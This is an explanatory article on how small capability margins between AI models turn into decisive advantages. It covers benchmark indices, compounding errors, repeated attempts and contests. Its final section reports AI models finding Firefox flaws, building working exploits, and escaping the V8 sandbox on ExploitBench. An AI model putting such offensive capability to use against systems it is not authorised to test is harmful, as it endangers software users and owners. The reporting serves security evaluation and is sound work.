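# How small capability margins between AI models become decisive advantages in specific domains

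## What counts as a small margin, and what counts as a decisive advantage?

A capability margin is how much better one AI model is than another. Among the strongest models, it is usually small. But in some kinds of work, a model that is only slightly better overall regularly succeeds where its rival almost always fails. The best-known example is software exploitation, which means turning a flaw in a program into a working attack. Protein design, mathematics and AI research may be others. Claims like these compare a margin with a difference in results, and both are easy to misread.

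### How testers measure a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A model's success rate is the share of tasks it completes or, for a single task, the share of its attempts that succeed. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. According to figures collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answers 92% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% of those in OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a hard American mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answers 87% of the OTIS Mock AIME questions and 25% of those in FrontierMath, which is harder still. By then GSM8K was saturated, meaning that strong models all scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three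 years.

A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and relies on different tests having some models in common. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's two results link the tests, so testers can compare A with C.

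The mathematics is that of item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4): WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

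| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same five-point gain, from 145 to 150, adds 10 percentage points on one test and 24 on the other. Epoch AI writes that where the curve is steep, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". But a five-point margin doesn't turn near-certain failure into success on either test.

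The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and placed every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, where only the differences between scores are meaningful. Calling a model at 174 "3% better" than one at 169 would therefore be a mistake. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very good at its speciality.

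### Points, months and computing power

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on the ECI, a new record. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the margin was five index points.

In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

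Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line is slightly larger than the gap between the two models. The line reaches about 168 when extended to mid-November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the very top of the 90% interval (164.5 to 174) that Epoch AI's analysis gave for the next record-setting model, so the jump was unusual but not outlandish.

Neither figure shows how long the lead will last. By November 17, eight days after the release, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the two models at the top of the index. A lead equal to four months of progress can disappear in a week if a rival's next model is almost ready.

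Individual scores are uncertain by roughly three points either way, so a gap of a few points can fall within the measurement error. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9, which is too close to rank them with any confidence. In November, Epoch AI changed its statistical method and began to estimate directly the odds that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) had put at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23. A lead of about three points can apparently be quite solid, probably because much of the uncertainty is shared. Each interval describes a model's distance from two anchor models, and an error in how far the scale extends beyond those anchors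 would shift the scores of all the leading models together. Astra's odds were only 72% against Claude Opus 5.5, which had shared the top spot with it in October.

Developers can inflate their models' scores on the index by tuning them for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI also lowers perfect results to 99.9% before it fits the curves, and Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the outcome.

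Testers can state a margin for a single domain in the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months.

A margin can also be a ratio of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The usual measure is effective training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the raw amount multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, better data and more efficient hardware. The paper cites the work behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as evidence that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Each gain of a fixed number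 of points then takes the same multiple of compute. If a five-point gain took three times the compute, for example, the next five points would take three times as much again. Small differences in score can therefore reflect enormous differences in compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under a common scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.

Points, months and compute don't describe the work a model can do, but its time horizon comes closer. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes widely used estimates. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still held in November 2026, Fable 5.2's five-point lead would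 mean it could complete tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could, at the same success rate. Two people who disagree about whether that lead is small may therefore be using different units.

### When a lead becomes decisive

How much a better model is worth also depends on what its user wants. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who work with AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants a higher success rate within each interval. That rate cannot exceed 100%, so in time she will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to increase the length of the longest task an agent can finish with a tolerable number of errors, which has no upper limit. Ordinary users are mostly in the first engineer's position. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably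 better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

A lead is a decisive advantage in a domain if it lets its holder reliably get results there that rivals or defenders cannot match or counter in time. One lucky success does not qualify, and neither does a spectacular result that a competitor reproduces or a defender neutralises before it has any effect.

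In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the similar phrase "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources great enough for its holder to dominate the world. A decisive advantage in one domain is much smaller. A company could hold one in protein design and still depend on others for chips, electricity and customers.

A small margin can become a decisive advantage in several ways. In a threshold effect, results stay near zero until capability passes some level, then rise quickly. An outsized return is a gain in results that is proportionally much larger than the gain in capability that produced it, and it doesn't require a threshold. For example, a fourteen-inch pizza is 40% wider than a ten-inch one but has almost twice the area. A positional reward goes to whoever is ahead, however small the lead, as when the first person to sign a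 lease gets the flat.

These three kinds of advantage differ most in what happens once rivals improve. A threshold stops conferring any advantage once every rival can pass it too. An outsized return shrinks as the capability gap narrows and ends when the gap closes. A positional reward may be permanent, because the loser can't recover the prize by improving later. These advantages can also combine, as when the first model to pass a threshold wins a prize that only one competitor can have.

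### Telling a decisive lead from a better score

A better score reflects a decisive advantage if results rose far more than general capability, rivals or defenders could not respond in time, and testers measured the difference fairly.

The ECI formula gives a baseline for how much results should rise as a model's general score improves. To go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 points, or eleven months of progress at the recent pace. On WeirdML it needs 35 points, or two and a half years. If five points are enough for the same rise in some other domain, then either results there climb far more steeply than on those two benchmarks, or the model has improved more in that domain than its general score suggests. A benchmark's slope depends partly on how varied its problems are. When the tasks are very similar, a model that can do one can probably do most of the others, so results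 climb steeply.

The gaps between models often vary from one test to another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports model scores from 79.5% to 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but from 27.6% to 64.9% on a robotics simulation. A high general score also doesn't guarantee that a model will do a particular job well. Hong gave six models, including the two index leaders, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

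Whether anyone can respond in time depends largely on who can get a comparable model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Once an open-weight model matches the leader in some domain, the leader is no longer the only one with that ability, and nobody can recall the copies. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often caught up with expensive closed ones in less than a year. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model of October 2026 level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Half a year is plenty of time to publish a proof first, but replacing the old control equipment in a power station may take far longer.

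Fair measurement depends mostly on elicitation, the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Unequal elicitation can create a gap between models or hide one, and a difference in the number of attempts is enough to do this. Many cybersecurity benchmarks count a single attempt at each task, but OpenAI scores its cyber ranges (simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack) on whether any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in five would pass such a test 97% of the time if the attempts were independent.

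Testers also have to be sure which model they are testing. Some early comparisons showed Mythos Preview about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. Epoch AI attributed this partly to testers using an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks so nearly saturated that they could not register a difference. Harder tests of the finished model showed a clear gap in building exploits. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how that model's safeguards refused some test questions. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own set of tests, the older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks. If the margin is only a few points, the choice of how to handle refusals could by itself decide which model ranks first.

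## How can a small difference in skill produce a large difference in results?

A small capability margin can become a large gap in results in four ways. Errors compound over long tasks, an easy check makes rare successes usable, some products are only as good as their weakest part, and contests reward whoever is ahead. The arithmetic behind each is simple, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real tasks.

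### Errors that compound over a long task

Suppose that a task takes H steps and that a model gets each one right with probability p, its step accuracy. If any error is fatal and the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p multiplied by itself H times. To find the longest task it can complete at a required success rate s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

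| Step accuracy | Longest task at 50% success | Success on a 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | 3% |
| 95% | about 14 steps | 19% |
| 97% | about 23 steps | 38% |
| 99% | about 69 steps | 72% |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | 97% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% makes the longest task it can complete half the time about ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% has about the same effect, although the gain is only 0.9 percentage points. When the success rate per step is close to 1, this length, in steps, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

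Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks understate progress. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy barely changes a model's score on such a benchmark but doubles the length of task it can complete. The next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. This is surprising partly because of the units, since a rise from 99% to 99.9% is also a tenfold cut in errors. That may be a huge and expensive improvement for a developer to make, even if it hardly changes the score on a short test.

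Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required almost no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Of seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went longer without a mistake, even though they had almost no room to improve on a single step.

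The researchers then gave stronger models a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's about 99.95%. At those rates, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about five, but GPT-5 could handle a list five times as long. The lengths are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per model. Newer models have since replaced all four.

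The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but in these experiments it fell as the turns went by. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with different mixtures of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made. They call this effect self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not eliminate it, but it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Where it occurs, a less accurate model makes its first mistake sooner, and that mistake makes further ones more likely.

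The same steps can also become harder inside a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B 100 chains of arithmetic and ran each one eight times at each of two lengths. When the chain ended at step 24, the model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs. When it continued to step 48, the model got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs. Further experiments traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Step accuracy therefore depends partly on the task, so a short test may not predict performance on a long one.

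Correlated errors can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. If a model makes ten errors across ten tasks of 100 steps each, its step accuracy is 99%. About 37% of the tasks should be flawless if the errors fall at random, but 90% are if all ten errors fall in the same task. Conversely, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the average success rate of ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones, faster than it would if errors were independent. A plausible reason is that agents stick to a wrong idea once they form it. But success was slightly higher on very long tasks than on long ones (50.5%), so length alone doesn't explain the results.

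METR's time horizons allow a check on more realistic work. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if an agent's risk of failure were constant for each minute of human working time, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones. The risk might therefore fall as a task goes on. Zhao proves that such curves cannot show whether it does, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and averaging many constant risks, some high and some low, produces a curve that looks like a falling risk. The averaged curve also has a gentler slope than the formula gives for any single task, so a lead will look smaller on a varied set of tasks than on one long task.

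Models can often repair their mistakes, which matters more than any of these complications. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary agent that goes wrong in 3% of its steps. After that, each further step carries a 5% chance that the damage becomes permanent. The agent has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps if it never repairs anything, and about a 60% chance if it has a 25% chance of repairing the damage at each step. Repair is then five times as likely as permanent damage, so only one error in six is fatal, and the rate of fatal errors drops from 3% to 0.5% per step. By the same arithmetic, a model that makes half as many errors and leaves half as large a share of them unrepaired can complete tasks four times as long.

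Real agents often recover from their errors, but far from always. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors within the same task. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. Agents that recovered fully completed more tasks, whereas partial recovery was about as bad as none. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the agents had come across evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling, and the sample contains no successful runs, so these figures don't show how often agents catch their errors in general. But they suggest that an agent that paid slightly more attention could have avoided many of the failures.

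A weaker model can also make up for low step accuracy with more computing. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the small model GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They treated every move as a separate job, told the model only the general strategy and the current position, and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by k votes is:

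$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the error rate per move drops from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. That is low enough for the system to get through a million moves, and it made no errors.

By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally on their running-total task. Their models had the whole history in context, including past mistakes, while each of Meyerson's moves started from a clean description of the position. That probably explains much of the difference. Voting works when a task can be split into small, well-defined steps and repeated samples don't share the same error. Even in the Hanoi puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting. When a task can be split into such steps, higher accuracy per step saves money but may not let a model do anything its rivals can't.

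### Many attempts and a cheap check

The chance that a model fails one attempt is 1 − p, where p now stands for success on the whole task. If attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

$$\text{chance of at least one success} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

In 100 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 10% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in a hundred has a 63% chance. To reach 95%, the weaker model needs about 3,000 attempts and the stronger one about 300. Anyone who can run ten times as many attempts can therefore get the same result with the weaker model, provided that the successes are easy to identify.

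Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, demonstrated this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. In a cheaper comparison, all the models used the same agent software:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost |
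|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

All of these models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. The stronger model's lead in single-attempt accuracy disappeared once the weaker model had a few more tries.

More attempts cannot help if p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while Pythia models solved none even with 10,000. A tester with a limited budget may be unable to make enough attempts to distinguish a tiny p from zero.

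An average success rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. A model that averages 10% might have a 10% chance on every problem, or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never solve the rest. Fifty attempts would bring the first model to over 99%, while the second would stay at 10%. Real models fall somewhere between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that on any single maths problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. Across a set of problems, improvement is much slower because a few very hard ones remain unsolved.

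Attempts can also differ in how many approaches they include, because some agents can abandon a failing approach and start another. In *h1* (2026), a paper on machine-checked mathematical proofs, single long attempts on five problems succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138. Doing at least as well with three separate attempts cost $202.

The argument so far assumes a reliable way to check answers. Brown and colleagues had none for a set of mathematical word problems, so they chose among the model's answers by majority vote or by another model's scores. With 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

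An imperfect check puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that it accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, and that the user keeps trying until it accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is:

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), p is 40%, T is 90% and F is 47%, which gives a ceiling of 56%. A model with p at 60% and the same check would have a ceiling of 74%, which the weaker model couldn't reach with any number of extra attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same problem in programming, where some programs pass a benchmark's original tests but fail a fuller set.

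If no mechanical check exists, the strongest model may be the best available checker. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a model with 117 billion parameters could pick out correct answers among samples from models with 4 to 12 billion, which the smaller models could not do for their own answers. The checker also came from a different family and had more training in reasoning, so its size may not explain the result. Still, whoever has the best model may gain both better attempts and a better way to choose among them.

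Where the checks come in a task also matters. Suppose two models with step accuracies of 99% and 98% attempt a 200-step task. If the only check comes at the end, the better model completes the task in 13% of attempts and the other in 1.8%, so they need about 7 and 57 attempts on average. If a program checks every step and the model can redo a failed one, they need about 202 and 204 steps in total. The weaker model therefore does nearly eight times as much work with a single check at the end, but only about 1% more when every step is checked.

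### Weakest links and fixed bars

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, whose thousands of other parts could not make up for it. The economist Michael Kremer took the name for a model of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In its simplest form, a product's expected value is its potential value V multiplied by the quality q of the work at every stage:

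$$\text{expected value} = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

A quality of 0.9 means the worker preserves 90% of the value on average, perhaps because they ruin one product in ten. With ten workers at 0.9, the product keeps 35% of its potential value. With ten at 0.95 it keeps 60%, and with ten at 0.99 it keeps 90%.

In this model, good workers are worth most alongside other good workers. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, and they form two pairs. If workers of equal quality pair up, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Firms that compete for workers therefore tend to sort them by skill, and small differences in skill become large differences in output and wages. Kremer used this to help explain the huge gap in wages between rich and poor countries.

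The same multiplication can mean that a better AI model adds almost no value. If nine stages have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.5, the product keeps 46% of its full value. Perfecting the first nine would raise that only to 50%. A better model helps most when the people, tools and data around it are already good, or when it improves the weakest stage.

Kremer's O-ring model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre workers at one stage cannot do the job of one excellent worker. That assumption is reasonable for surgeons, but it fails for AI models wherever a firm can run a mediocre model fifty times and keep the best result. O-ring effects should therefore be strongest at stages where checking the results is difficult or a second attempt is impossible.

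Many products also have to clear a fixed bar. A bridge must carry its load, and a proof must have no gaps. Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, and a new model is better by half a standard deviation. If the bar is at the old model's average, the pass rate rises from 50% to 69%. If the bar is three standard deviations above that average, the pass rate rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, almost five times as high. The same improvement has a larger proportional effect on a harder task, although the new model still fails more than 99% of the time. These gains depend on the bar staying fixed. If defenders or regulators raise it as models improve, the pass rate may not rise at all.

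Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that a firm can respond to better AI by rearranging its work. In their theory, production is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. The firm can also hand several consecutive steps to AI as a chain and have a person check only the final result. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. Chaining saves checking time, but a chain succeeds only if every step does.

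One of their examples has two steps. The first takes a person 6 units of time and is hard for AI. The second takes a person 8 units, or 4 to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and is easy for AI. AI quality, α, runs from 0 to 1. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α to the power of 11. The cheapest arrangement changes twice as α rises:

| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Expected time |
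|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or lower | person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.80 | person does the hard step, AI the easy one | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | person does the hard step, AI the easy one | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, person checks the end | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both, person checks the end | 4.0 |

Raising AI quality from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a unit of time, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 saves more than six. A firm switches to the chain at a quality of about 0.92. Above that point, the benefit of each further improvement is almost thirty times as large because it makes both steps more reliable, although total time doesn't drop suddenly at the switch itself. Two models of nearly equal quality can therefore lead a firm to organise the same work differently if one is below the switch and the other above it.

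Whether a firm gives a step to AI also depends on the neighbouring steps. In another example, AI succeeds at a step only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step more cheaply if it stood alone. The firm still gives it to AI because it sits between two steps that AI does well, and chaining all three takes 15.6 units of time instead of 35.4. If the steps that suit AI are scattered through a job, the firm may not use AI at all.

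Demirer and colleagues tested the theory by combining records of AI use with data on the order of tasks in various jobs. AI did consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given step when it also did the neighbouring ones. These results support the idea of chains, but they do not show that firms reorganise when AI quality crosses a threshold. The theory also assumes that a person's check at the end of a chain is reliable and that errors at different steps are independent. If checking a long chain takes much more time than checking a single step, much of the advantage disappears.

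### Contests

In a contest, a model's result depends on how it compares with its rivals. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a rating and predicts the result of a game from the difference. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then:

$$\text{A's expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so in a game without draws it equals the chance of winning. The curve has the same S-shape as the ECI formula's.

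| Rating lead | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning most of 101 games |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 53% | 72% |
| 50 points | 57% | 93% |
| 400 points | 91% | almost 100% |

A lead of 20 or 50 points makes little difference in a single game. If a $1 million prize depends on one game, a player who is 50 points ahead can expect $571,000 on average and the other player $429,000. The winner takes the whole prize, but it is still hard to predict who will win. The leader's chances are lower against more rivals. If the same formula extends to ten players, a leader who is 50 points ahead of nine equal rivals has only a 13% chance of finishing first.

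A small lead in skill matters more when a contest is repeated, because luck largely cancels out. Over 101 games, the player with the 50-point lead wins the match 93% of the time. Winning one contest may also help the winner in the next, as when research speeds up further research. An early win could then grow into a lasting lead, even if it depended heavily on luck.

Elo ratings reduce skill to a single number, which can't represent a cycle where model A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Such cycles can occur when some styles of play are effective against particular others. The model with the highest average rating may then lose to the opponent it most needs to beat.

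Markets can reward a small lead without any formal contest. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen used two conditions to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. Customers don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and the best performer can serve a larger audience without much extra effort. A singer works no harder on a recording if a million people buy it instead of a thousand. When both conditions hold, earnings rise much faster than talent.

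Software fits the second condition well. Suppose customers value one AI service at $100 and its rival at $95. At equal prices, they all choose the better service, so a 5% advantage in quality wins 100% of the sales. But the rival can cut its price. If the rival is free, the better service can sell for no more than about $5, so a company with a small lead can win the whole market and earn very little from it.

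The better service also needs enough computing power to serve every customer. If it can handle only 40% of them, the rest go to the rival, even when the difference in quality is clear. And if most customers can't tell the two services apart, as with ordinary uses of the strongest models, they have no reason to switch.

### Which domains should show a strong effect?

A small margin should matter most in a domain with long chains of steps, a cheap check on the result, a fixed bar for success and a reward for being first. Some of these features matter only in combination. The 200-step task from above shows how, with step accuracies of 99% and 98%, a reliable check at the end and a budget of ten attempts. The better model succeeds at least once 76% of the time, and the other 16%. Changing one condition at a time gives very different results:

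| Change to the task | Better model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 16% |
| 10 steps instead of 200 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| No check, so the user must pick one attempt blindly | 13% | 1.8% |
| Up to four errors allowed | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 attempts instead of 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The weaker model rarely succeeds when a task has many steps and a strict standard for success. Without a way to check results, the better model still succeeds more than seven times as often, but it fails too often for its lead to be decisive. Checking makes its successes usable, but also those of any rival that can make enough attempts. Easy verification therefore helps the better model most when something limits the number of attempts, such as laboratory costs, a deadline or a defender who notices the failures.

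Even when attempts are unlimited, the better model can regain its advantage if there is a reward for succeeding first. If both models keep trying at the same pace until one succeeds, the better model finishes first about 88% of the time. The weaker model would need to make nearly eight attempts for each one the better model makes to have an even chance.

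## What happens when a slightly stronger model looks for and exploits software flaws?

Breaking into software has most of the features that should make a small margin matter. An attack usually takes many steps, a computer can check whether it worked, and one that stops halfway may be worthless. A real attack requires both discovery, which means finding a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could misuse), and exploitation, which means building a working attack, or exploit, from it. A model can be good at discovery and still almost always fail at exploitation. The public evidence of a jump in 2026 is much stronger for exploitation than for discovery.

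### The Firefox trial

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then gave the model several hundred chances to turn such flaws into exploits. An exploit counted only if it could read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits that worked only in Anthropic's test environment. Finding a flaw had cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

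In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the trial with Claude Mythos Preview, which built a working exploit 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. Both models worked from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so the comparison doesn't measure their ability to find flaws. Because the 181 successes are counted by attempt, a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of them.

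The older model did produce two exploits, at a cost of about $2,000 each. If its success rate had stayed the same, 181 exploits would have cost around $360,000, which a large company or a government could easily afford.

In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data). They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program.

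| Severity of the crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Level 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it was the only one to take complete control of a target, though it did so in only about one run in 700.

### Exploiting flaws that are already known

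*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a benchmark that tests only exploitation. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Google had already fixed all of them, and the model receives both the faulty version and the fix. The benchmark divides the path from flaw to attack into 16 capabilities on five levels and measures how far the model gets. At the lowest level, the model only has to get the faulty code to run. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the sandbox (a walled-off area that limits the damage), reach beyond the sandbox and finally run any code it chooses. A program checks each capability, so a model can't get credit for an exploit that it only describes.

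The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely trigger the flaws, but they almost never got beyond the sandbox. In the main version of the test, Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws. In a second version, the testing software prompted models to continue if they stopped early and warned them as they neared the 300-turn limit. Across both versions, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). No other model succeeded on any of the flaws under the same conditions.

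Better elicitation helped its rivals a little. Lee and Brumley found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reach the top level on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. By late May, the public leaderboard listed one rival model with two successes, again only with its developer's software. Differences in software can therefore explain a gap of one or two flaws, but they can hardly explain a gap of twenty. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

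Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws and nothing for a partial one, so a model that gets only as far as the fourth level every time earns nothing. Reliability also matters because an attacker may get only one try. Mythos Preview's exploit for one flaw worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for it worked only some of the time.

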